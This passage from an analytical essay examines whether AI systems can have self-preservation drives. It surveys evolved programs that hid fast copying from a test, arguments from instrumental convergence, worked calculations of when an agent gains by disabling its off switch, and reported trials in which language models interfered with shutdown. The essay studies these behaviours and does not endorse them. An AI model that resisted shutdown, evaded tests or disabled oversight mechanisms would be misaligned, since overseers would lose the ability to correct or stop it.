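Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. The organisms evolved to perform the useful calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could still benefit from the calculation afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

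Playing dead meets the definition of an instinct. The organisms inherited it rather than learning it individually, particular inputs triggered it, and the programs were too simple to have reasoned it out. It also kept them from being deleted. It is only a protective reflex, and the evidence is a researcher's account of an experiment that went wrong, not a study of self-preservation. But it is a self-preservation instinct that evolved in an electronic system, even though the experimenter was trying to prevent it.

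This matters for the strongest version of the evolution claim, which S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, defends in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He argues that only a "fully Darwinian process" could give an AI goals independent of its makers' intentions. He thinks even a faithful silicon copy of the human brain would not be enough, because an AI would need quite different things from its surroundings than people do. He concludes that AI will have only the values we choose for it. But he reaches this conclusion by setting aside artificial life, which includes Ofria's organisms. They went through a Darwinian process and developed behaviour that nobody had chosen for them. Raza's argument therefore gives no reason to think that electronic systems cannot have survival goals of their own.

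### Copying without a designer

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote the first self-copying program themselves, so a sceptic could object that a living designer supplied the essential ingredient. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) did not write one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In the simple language they used, only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while running. The researchers did not score or reward the programs.

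In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves had taken over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation. When the researchers ran 1,000 new soups for only 128 rounds, self-copiers took over three, so very few soups can have started with a successful copier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

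Some of the same researchers have since corrected that conclusion. In 2024 they could detect self-copiers only once these had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested single programs with a new method, running each through five generations of copying. The soup produced about 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Generating bytes completely at random took about 29 million programs, but making roughly half the bytes instructions reduced this to 450,000. So interaction is not an especially good way to find self-copiers, although they cannot spread without it. Chance alone can supply the starting point of evolution, which makes that starting point look even less special.

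Self-copying programs may not arise by themselves in every computer language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can in principle run any program. Self-copiers quickly took over when the researchers put one in by hand, but none appeared by itself, even after billions of runs. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, which they suspect is too long to arise by chance. Lewontin's conditions don't require a particular material, but a population has to meet them before it can evolve, and in some media that may never happen.

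Most of these programs copied themselves without doing anything to avoid destruction. A partial exception appeared when the researchers used another language, Forth, and put all the code on one long tape. The computer repeatedly started running code at random places on the tape, and starting in the middle of a self-copier's working code usually caused an error. The self-copiers that evolved tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of the working part. The researchers think this padding made errors less likely but also led to fewer copies.

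### When selection favours protection

A simple calculation shows when such a price is worth paying. Suppose 1% of the programs in a population avoid threats and the rest do not. In each round an avoider survives with probability 0.90 and an ordinary program with probability 0.80. Avoiding threats uses up processor time, so a surviving avoider makes 5% fewer copies. Offspring always take after their parents. The avoiders' fitness relative to the others is

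w = (0.90 × 0.95) / 0.80 = 0.855 / 0.80 ≈ 1.07

The population starts with one avoider for every 99 ordinary programs, and this ratio grows by a factor of *w* each round. Avoiders make up half the population after *n* rounds, when *w*ⁿ reaches 99, which takes about 70 rounds. After about 70 more, they make up 99%.

If a keeper deletes half of the avoiders in every round, their relative fitness falls to about 0.53, and after ten rounds only about one program in 52,000 is an avoider. The deletions reverse the outcome even though the hardware, programs and threats are the same as before.

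The result is quite sensitive to the numbers. If avoiding threats reduced a program's copies by 12% instead of 5%, the avoiders would die out even without a keeper. At 5%, a keeper could reverse their advantage by deleting only 7% of them in each round. But a new kind of avoider that the keeper caught only 5% of the time would spread, and Ofria's organisms evolved to escape detection in this way.

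Here, as with Godfrey-Smith's funnel-web spiders, selection favours survival only when it leads to more copies, or to a higher score if a researcher decides which programs get copied. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that researchers in Freiburg evolved to play the video game Q\*bert. It learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the platform along with its own character. The program earned points for the enemy's death, and a bug kept the game from counting the death of the program's character, so the program did this repeatedly.

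At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that four billion years of evolution have shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate", according to Quanta Magazine. He added that the last four years have shown that AI agents can acquire a will to survive.

Harari's first statement is too strong. *E. coli* protects itself without lying, by swimming away from poisons. Ofria's organisms are probably the best example in Harari's favour because they evolved something like deception, but they did so because a test deleted any mutant that visibly copied faster. Evolution does not show that everything that develops will come to value its own survival. In the example above, the avoiders vanish when there is a keeper. Harari's second statement is about AI agents of the past few years, so whether it is true depends on experiments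 with those agents, not on the previous four billion years of evolution.

### Wild and domesticated machines

Some people expect competition between AI systems to work like the example without the keeper. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview recorded between 2016 and 2019 that if people do not program advanced AI correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed the idea in the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*.

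Hendrycks argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions, because there are many different AI systems, each generation inherits much from the one before, and developers keep and copy the successful ones. He also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or can expect favours in return, and he doubts that such circumstances will hold between advanced AIs and humans. He expects companies and governments competing with their rivals to hand more and more decisions to the most effective systems, and he expects those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking.

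Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. They argue that the conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting, so they hold in a dog breeder's kennel as well as in a forest, but that only blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, tends to produce selfish creatures.

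Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to build, copy and release. Breeders made most dogs friendly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed, and AI companies likewise try to remove behaviour that their customers dislike. But the result depends on what the keepers want, so domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could develop lethal AI.

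They give two more reasons to think that AI evolves in a less Darwinian way than animals do. Companies copy one another's ideas, so lines of descent mix. Engineers also make large, planned changes, whereas mutations are mostly small and always unplanned. Both differences make it harder for a selfish trait to build up gradually within a single line.

The comparison with domestic animals is only partly reassuring. In his own summary of the paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry observes that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and struggle when people try to slaughter them, despite thousands of years of breeding. But these animals inherited a survival instinct from wild ancestors, and breeders failed to remove it. AI systems have no such ancestors, though language models may pick up something similar from human writing.

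Competition between companies might still produce selfish AI that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation, an intensely competitive industry that has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Boudry mentions that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures, and that the legal settlements helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But a disposition to resist shutdown might be much harder for customers, or even developers, to notice than an aeroplane crash.

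Boudry and Friederich consider the argument that an AI could hide selfish motives from the people selecting it. They call this argument circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide anything. Deception could instead build up gradually over many generations, but they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

Ofria's experiment is a precedent for the gradual version. His organisms had no motives to hide, and their ancestor could only copy itself. The test deleted the mutants that were visibly faster and left those whose speed didn't show up in it. However, these organisms copied themselves whenever Ofria wasn't testing them. When developers make every copy of a language model, a hidden disposition to resist shutdown could spread only if it came along with something the developers wanted.

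In evolving programs, a trait can survive selection against it when it is tied to a useful one. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in a system called Aevol, where digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the penalty for releasing it, most populations soon stopped, but some never did. In those populations, the genes for releasing the substance overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. If persistence at a task and resistance to interruption depended on the same parts of a neural network, developers might have similar trouble separating them. Nobody has shown that they do, but such an overlap could let an unwanted trait survive domestication.

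Keepers can also get protective features they never asked for. When researchers evolve programs to perform a task, the programs often fill up with useless code, even though the researchers score them only on the task. Sometimes there is so much of it that the whole process becomes extremely slow. A mutation in useless code does no harm, so programs with plenty of it have more offspring that work as well as their parents. Like the padding in the Forth programs, the useless code provides protection without responding to danger.

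The two sides agree on the worst case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, they would resemble domestic animals that had gone feral. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent systems competing in this way could be very dangerous and would probably resist being switched off. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own changes, in which case selection would still not be blind. Hendrycks thinks competition will push us towards this situation, while Boudry sees no sign that we are heading there. They therefore disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of copying, which the theory of evolution can't settle.

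### Is training a kind of evolution?

Most AI systems today did not evolve as Tierra's programs did. Developers train them, usually by *gradient descent*. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ. A formula called the loss, *L*, measures how badly the network is doing on its training examples. Training repeatedly makes the change

θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Each step makes the network slightly better at the examples.

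Training a network this way involves no population, offspring or deaths. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, notes that an organism that dies young affects later generations only by leaving no offspring, whereas even a poor intermediate version of a network helps determine the next adjustment. In this respect training is more like an individual learning from its mistakes, although, like evolution, it gives every running copy its dispositions from the start.

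Drexler puts more weight on what the process rewards. Every living thing descends from ancestors that all stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so survival shaped all of its abilities. Training rewards a network for predicting text, answering questions or following instructions, but not normally for continuing to exist. Drexler concludes that AI systems do not develop organism-like survival drives by default. Like Boudry and Friederich, he compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals.

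His conclusion is only about what systems are like by default. He says that people could deliberately build a system with such drives, and in a footnote he lists several ways self-preserving behaviour might arise unintentionally. They include learning from human behaviour, economic pressure on AI systems, and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts in an environment and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward.

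A simulated robot can illustrate the last of these. Suppose it earns one point for every step it takes, up to and including the one on which it falls into a pit, and has a 0.80 chance of avoiding the pit at each step. It will take 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 steps on average. If its chance of avoiding the pit rises to 0.90, it will take 10 steps on average and earn twice as many points. Training that increases the score will therefore make the robot better at avoiding pits. This produces the same kind of protective behaviour that selection favoured among the avoiders, without any robot reproducing or inheriting anything.

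The robot would still have no learned response to its off switch, because nothing in its training connected the switch with its score. Drexler similarly says that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. A trained system's protective behavior depends on what lowered its score in training. A survival drive as broad as a mouse's would probably need training in which many different threats lowered the score and many different responses prevented the loss.

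Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* draws a sharper distinction, citing Drexler in support. It describes the "goals" of evolved creatures as non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and go with a sense of self, and the programmed "goals" of digital systems as narrow and dependent on context. This may well describe current systems, but as a general rule it conflates where a goal comes from with what the goal is like. LeCun's proposed cost module, for example, would give a robot drives that held in every context and that it could not change, even though a designer had put them there.

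Training and design can therefore both produce protective behaviour without natural selection. The claim that self-preservation has to evolve is false if it is about behaviour. A defender would have to say that protective behaviour counts as self-preservation only if natural selection produced it.

### What a response is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan provided the most developed theory for a defence of this kind in 1984. On her account, the function of a part or a behaviour is whatever its ancestors did that explains why it still exists. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The thumping noise they also made did not help, so only pumping is the heart's function.

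The theory's main advantage is that it explains how a thing can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. If function depended only on what a thing does now, it would be hard to say what the heart was failing to do. Similarly, a rabbit with a brain injury that makes it run towards foxes has an escape response that has gone wrong. The theory suggests that a response is *for* self-preservation only if it exists because similar responses preserved the creature's ancestors.

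Donald Davidson invented the usual test case in 1987, although he had a different question in mind. In his story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the same flash turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson thought Swampman could not really recognise them, because he had never met them. Other philosophers noticed that Swampman is also a problem for Millikan. Swampman's heart pumps blood and keeps him alive, but on her theory it has no function because it has no ancestors. Millikan accepted this consequence.

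Suppose the lightning makes a rabbit instead. When a fox appears, the rabbit's brain responds as an ordinary rabbit's would, and the rabbit runs just as fast. On Millikan's theory, its running has no function. If it escapes and breeds, its descendants' running will eventually acquire a function, because running will have helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The descendants' legs, brains and chances of escape could be the same as the first rabbit's.

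Many people reject the theory for this reason, but one can also accept the theory as an account of what "for" means in biology. Either way, the theory can't be used to predict whether an animal or a machine will protect itself, because the first rabbit will be as hard for the fox to catch as the rabbit's descendants.

Millikan's theory doesn't exclude machines, because its condition concerns copying and success rather than biological material. Ofria's organisms stop copying in the test environment because their ancestors survived by doing so, which gives the behaviour a function in Millikan's sense. She also allows the things people make to take functions from their makers' purposes, so the function of the braking robots' response is to avoid collisions. The only machine that would clearly fail her condition is one that neither evolved nor had a maker. If lightning struck a scrapyard and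 happened to assemble one of those robots, it would brake for an approaching object like the others, but on Millikan's account braking would not be the function of its circuit.

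## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

A machine with no disposition to protect itself, whether from evolution, training or design, might still do so because it works out that it needs to stay on. Hinton and Bengio argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it can do nothing more towards that goal once it is off. This argument also applies to systems without instincts or a nervous system.

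The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he expected any efficient goal-directed system to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources, and avoid destruction or shutdown. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones, a thesis he called *instrumental convergence*. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such agents to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

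The best-known illustration is Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which disables its off-switch because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024, *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*).

### What the argument assumes

The argument sounds as if it applies to anything with a goal, but it works only if four conditions hold:

1. The system has a goal that depends on what happens in the future.
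2. It can predict that some events would stop it from working towards that goal.
3. It can affect whether those events happen.
4. It has no stronger reason to let them happen.

MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, plans ahead to win, so it arguably meets the first condition. But *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) points out that MuZero has no information that people could switch it off and no way to stop them. The fact that it doesn't resist shutdown is therefore no evidence against the argument.

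### A worked example

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it works, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. After each step, there is a 0.2 chance that someone switches the agent off for good, after which it earns nothing. The agent can accept this risk or spend one step disabling the switch, during which it earns nothing but is safe from shutdown.

If the agent accepts the risk, the expected value *V* of its future is the point it earns now plus the discounted value of being in the same position one step later, if it is still running:

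V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V

This gives *V* = 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. If the agent disables the switch, it will earn a point at every later step. Those points would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if they started at once, but the one-step delay reduces their value to 9. An agent that maximises its expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though it gets no points for survival itself.

Small changes to the example reverse the result:

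| Version | Accept the risk | Disable the switch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3.6 | 9 | disable |
| Each working step costs 1 point | −3.6 | −9 | accept |
| Shutdown earns a single reward of 10 | 10 | 9 | accept |
| A reward one step later counts half as much | 1.7 | 1 | accept |
| The job ends after four more steps | 2.6 | 2.4 | accept |

If working loses the agent points, running longer only loses it more. A shutdown reward of 10 points is worth exactly as much as working forever, so the agent has no reason to use a step to prevent shutdown.

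The right reward for shutdown is hard to choose because the agent leaves the switch alone only if the reward is between about 8.4 and 13.9 points. At 20 points, the agent would do better to spend an unrewarded step switching itself off, which is worth 18, than to leave the switch alone, which is worth about 16.4. The range depends on how much reward the agent expects from working. If the reward for working doubled to 2 points a step, a shutdown reward of 10 would be too small and the agent would disable the switch again.

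Thornley proves more generally that, under certain conditions, agents that prefer their shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to get it pressed. He also shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. In the original version of the example, the agent would spend up to nine steps without reward to disable the switch. If a reward one step later counted 0.99 times as much instead of 0.9, it would spend up to about 300. This is awkward for developers because an agent needs patience to be useful on long tasks.

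### Death as a reward of zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied death in a family of idealised agents that includes AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could generate, although no computer could run AIXI. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They represent the chance of death by letting the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. If the probabilities add up to 0.8, for example, the chance of death is the remaining 0.2.

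An agent that maximises reward provably treats death just like a state in which it earns zero reward for ever. It needs no explicit idea of death, only the ability to predict that certain actions lead to no further reward, so the second condition of the argument is easier to meet than it sounds.

They then considered an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and for which death counts as zero reward. If its rewards are never negative and it can expect to earn something by staying alive, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is enough to make the agent seek death instead of avoiding it. Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change what this kind of agent does, but here it does because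 the value of death stays at zero. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't make an agent want to survive, since the agent is equally intelligent in both cases.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, before it could become much more dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent would create other dangers.

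AIXI is bad at learning about mortal danger. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it can't learn from that. In the long run it becomes certain that it will survive its actual course of action, however dangerous, though it can still believe that jumping off a cliff would be fatal if it never jumps. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because the deaths of some animals affect which dispositions the next generation inherits. An agent that learns only from its own life has no such correction, so it can fail to recognise danger even when it has an excellent reason to avoid it.

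### How many goals favour staying on

The result depends on the rewards, so it matters how many possible rewards favour survival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They argue that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, and they cite LeCun and Zador's essay as an example of the opposing view, that worries about power-seeking AI come from treating machines like people.

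"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" considers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows its current state. A *reward function* assigns each state a number, and a *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state. The paper's main result on shutdown concerns policies that earn the highest possible average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up.

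Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states: a left-hand room, a right-hand room, or shutdown. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on. With 100 states, including shutdown, and 100 different rewards, the agent does best by staying on in 99% of the assignments.

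The theorem covers much more complicated environments. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where exchanging some states for others turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Neither set can share states with any other outcome that could be best. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so it makes a very small set. In Pac-Man, most rearrangements favour avoiding a ghost that would end the game at once, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

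Turner and colleagues conclude that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Their theorem is about the best possible policies, which real systems rarely learn. In most real tasks, an agent also can't observe everything, and developers don't choose rewards at random.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. In the three-state example, splitting shutdown into seven Dreamland states would make it the best choice in seven ninths of the assignments. Either developers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or the number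 of states is a poor guide to what a sensible agent would do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer. He seems right, because nobody would expect an agent to change its mind about shutdown just because someone had described shutdown in more detail.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár developed a version of the theorem for trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have worked perfectly in training. In some new situations, most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that this assumption treats training as if it taught nothing about new cases. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. So the theorems show that many possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but not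 how common those goals are among the systems people build.

### From having a reason to acting on it

Hinton told Quanta Magazine that an intelligent agent would realise that it needs to survive, even if nobody gave it that goal. When the reporter put his argument to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, she replied that it is very old and rests on a mistaken idea of how intelligence works. A person sent to get coffee, she said, doesn't start gathering all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can interfere. She added that nobody imagines Sora, a system that generates videos, worrying about being shut off before it finishes one. She thinks people suspect chatbots of this only because chatbots use language.

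Sora, like MuZero, is a weak counterexample because nothing suggests that it can predict its own shutdown or do anything about it. The coffee example is stronger. People can see that more money and power would help them with almost any errand, yet they rarely go to extremes to get them, because they care about other things too. Thorstad similarly says that money from robbing a bank would help him reach many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

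Hinton's claim that an agent could *realise* that survival would help is therefore well supported. Whether the agent would act on this depends on its other goals. In the worked example, disabling the switch gains the agent about 5.4 points. If it also counted interfering with people's decisions as a loss of 6, it would leave the switch alone, even though it understood exactly how much it would lose by being shut down.

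Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. The last bias favours staying on, because an agent that is off has no choices. The bias against chance could favour either staying on or shutting down, because an agent can end the uncertainty about its off switch by disabling it or by pressing it. These biases don't guarantee what an agent will choose. Thorstad reports that Gallow also doubts they would lead an agent to take power from humanity, since a world with fewer people to interact with might offer fewer options.

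*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the incentive to avoid human interference doesn't depend on any assumption about which goals are likely, because it follows from what any agent needs to keep pursuing a goal. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict behaviour. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also consider the exact force of convergence arguments an open question. They compare AI systems with countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

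Another doubt is about what it means for survival to "promote" a goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that dangerous forms of convergence aren't supported by accounts based on raising the probability of the goal or by accounts based on how well the result fits it. The probability account faces a difficulty when an agent can be replaced. If the owner of a coffee robot will send an identical one whenever the first stops, shutting down the first barely lowers the chance of coffee. The robot then has a reason to survive only if its goal is to be the one that fetches the coffee, not just for the coffee to arrive. This doesn't undermine the worked example, where the reward stops when the agent does, but it shows that the wording of a goal can determine whether survival promotes it.

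### Boudry on HAL

Boudry discusses the argument in his essay on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected. In the Human Progress version, he says the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In a loose sense, a chess program has the goal of winning, but that goal covers only one game or even one move. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. As in *What Does AI Want?*, he thinks we wrongly project the lasting goals of evolved creatures onto machines.

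The chess program, like MuZero, has no information about its plug, so its behavior isn't evidence of how a program with that information would act. Boudry's advice to designers is more persuasive. He recommends making AI goals conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. A time limit does help in the worked example. With four steps of work left, the agent leaves the switch alone, but with five it would gain slightly by disabling it. Telling the agent to earn points "only while you are running" would not help, because the original agent already earns points only while running, which is why it disables the switch.

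One way to make Boudry's idea more precise is to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated agents that collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made the game last longer. The trained agents were almost equally likely to choose each game length, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they had. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that competence at a task always brings a preference for continuing. However, Thorstad points out that such agents sometimes pass up extra coins from a longer game. They are also far simpler than the agents people worry about.

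Boudry also suggests a rule that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. This works in the original example, because disabling the switch would then be worth nothing, compared with 3.6 for leaving it alone. But if some attempts went undetected, the rule would remove the incentive only if it caught at least 60% of them. The rule would also backfire on an agent that lost a point at every step. A reward of zero would be an improvement for that agent, so it would resist shutdown to trigger the penalty.

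Boudry says it would be foolish to design an AI that resists its makers, and few people would disagree. But developers train today's most capable systems instead of writing goals into them and, as Thornley notes, have little idea what goes on inside those systems. Boudry has shown that a machine with goals need not resist shutdown, but not that developers know how to build capable machines that reliably won't resist it.

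### Being asked to stop

The fourth condition is that the agent has no stronger reason to allow shutdown, and a person's request might be such a reason. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop.

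A request to stop is also evidence of danger, because the people making it may have noticed something the system missed. Suppose that after such a request, the agent in the example thinks there is a 5% chance that continuing will cause a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 200 points, and a 95% chance that continuing will earn the usual 9. Continuing is then worth (0.95 × 9) − (0.05 × 200), or about −1.5 points, and stopping is worth zero, so the agent will stop.

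This works only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss. Thornley would reply that developers find it difficult to train an agent to care reliably about what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still respond to an urgent warning. He says his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". That is reasonable for catastrophes, but an agent that would stop for an emergency might still resist a routine shutdown it saw no need for.

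People might change an agent's goal before switching it off, and Omohundro expected agents to resist this too. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. If they are right, an agent could have a reason to avoid shutdown but no rational obligation to keep the goal that provides the reason.

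### A derived goal is not an instinct

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", whereas Bostrom called self-preservation an instrumental value. Bostrom's term better describes what the argument establishes, because the self-preservation in it is reasoned out from some further goal, which an instinct, as defined here, is not.

A derived goal of self-preservation disappears when it no longer serves the final goal. The agent in the example ignores its switch when its job is nearly over, and LeCun made much the same point about the robot that has already delivered the coffee. A reflex continues even when it serves no goal. A fly jumps away from a dark shape on a screen that can't hurt it, and a robot with a locust's circuit would brake for a balloon. Removing a machine's reason to resist shutdown therefore helps show which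 kind of self-preservation it has.

The distinction is less sharp when we ask where instincts come from. In animals, too, survival serves another end, reproduction. Boudry observes that evolution didn't make creatures want to spread their genes, but gave them immediate goals, such as finding food and safety, that tended to lead to offspring. A rabbit too old to breed still runs from a fox because selection favored an urge to flee that persists even when fleeing no longer helps it reproduce.

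### From a means to a habit

Training could do something similar in machines. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value collecting keys for its own sake, as well as opening chests. When the researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

Staying on could begin as a means to other goals and become a goal itself. Suppose an agent is trained on thousands of tasks in which an interruption lowers its score and it can sometimes prevent the interruption. At first it might work out each time that shutdown would keep it from finishing. But if avoiding shutdown nearly always raised its score, training might strengthen a direct response to any sign of shutdown, without that reasoning. The agent would then resist even when its task was complete. Psychologists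 draw a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. To tell them apart, they train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. Rats with little training soon press less, while rats with a great deal of training often keep pressing.

Such a habit would meet most of the definition of an instinct, because particular signs would trigger it and the agent would no longer derive it from another goal. Whether it was also unlearned would depend on whether training counts as individual learning. The habit could also reflect dangers that AIXI would never learn about, because training can compare many runs, including those that ended early.

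As with the simulated robot and its off switch, no such habit would form unless training connected interruptions with the score. Training that rewarded agents for stopping when asked might instill the opposite habit. Thorstad also doubts that the keys experiment shows how more capable systems would behave, because language models learn from a vast range of text and can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a model could still make a mistake it can explain, as people do. A habit of this kind might explain why some language models continued to resist shutdown after researchers told them to allow it, but nobody has shown that it does.

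## Survival behaviour in language models

Unlike AIXI and MuZero, language models learn from what people have written, and people want to stay alive. A model might therefore behave as if it had a survival instinct despite having no body or ancestors, and without working out that survival would help it reach its goals.

### How writing could pass on an instinct

Russell described this route at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026. From the late 1950s until about 2020, he said, researchers tried to build machines that choose actions likely to serve their own interests. Then the field "started just imitating human beings", Hindustan Times reported. He expects imitation to pass on people's wishes to stay alive, be rich, find a spouse and win votes.

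In the first stage of training, a language model reads a passage and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Its loss on each word is

loss = −log₂ p

where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used. Suppose a story reads "The ice cracked beneath her, and she" and the next word is "scrambled". A model that has learned nothing about danger might give that word a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits. A model that expects people to save themselves might give it 1 in 20, for a loss of about 4.3 bits. Training reduces the loss, so it strengthens whatever internal patterns help to predict how people respond to danger.

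At this stage the model only continues text. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, and they may connect it to tools that send emails or run commands. A move the model would previously have written for a threatened character in a story can then become an action on a real computer.

A model that imitates people won't always try to survive, because people also write about soldiers who sacrifice themselves and employees who retire without complaint. Its behaviour should therefore depend heavily on which kind of character its instructions suggest. That character need not be human. Anthropic's researchers traced one model's attempts at blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Next Web (2026). They mainly blame text about machines like HAL 9000, a much smaller body of writing than Russell does, since he holds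 that almost any human writing could pass on the wish to survive.

### Interrupting a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, ran the tests with mathematical problems that Marshall describes. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. One model interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

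Most models interfered with shutdown far less often. When the researchers gave no instruction about shutdown, eight of the thirteen interfered at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced that to six. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed it unless the researchers told them not to. All these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which therefore can't by itself explain why Grok 4 usually interfered when its predecessor, Grok 3, did not. Differences in later training probably matter a great deal.

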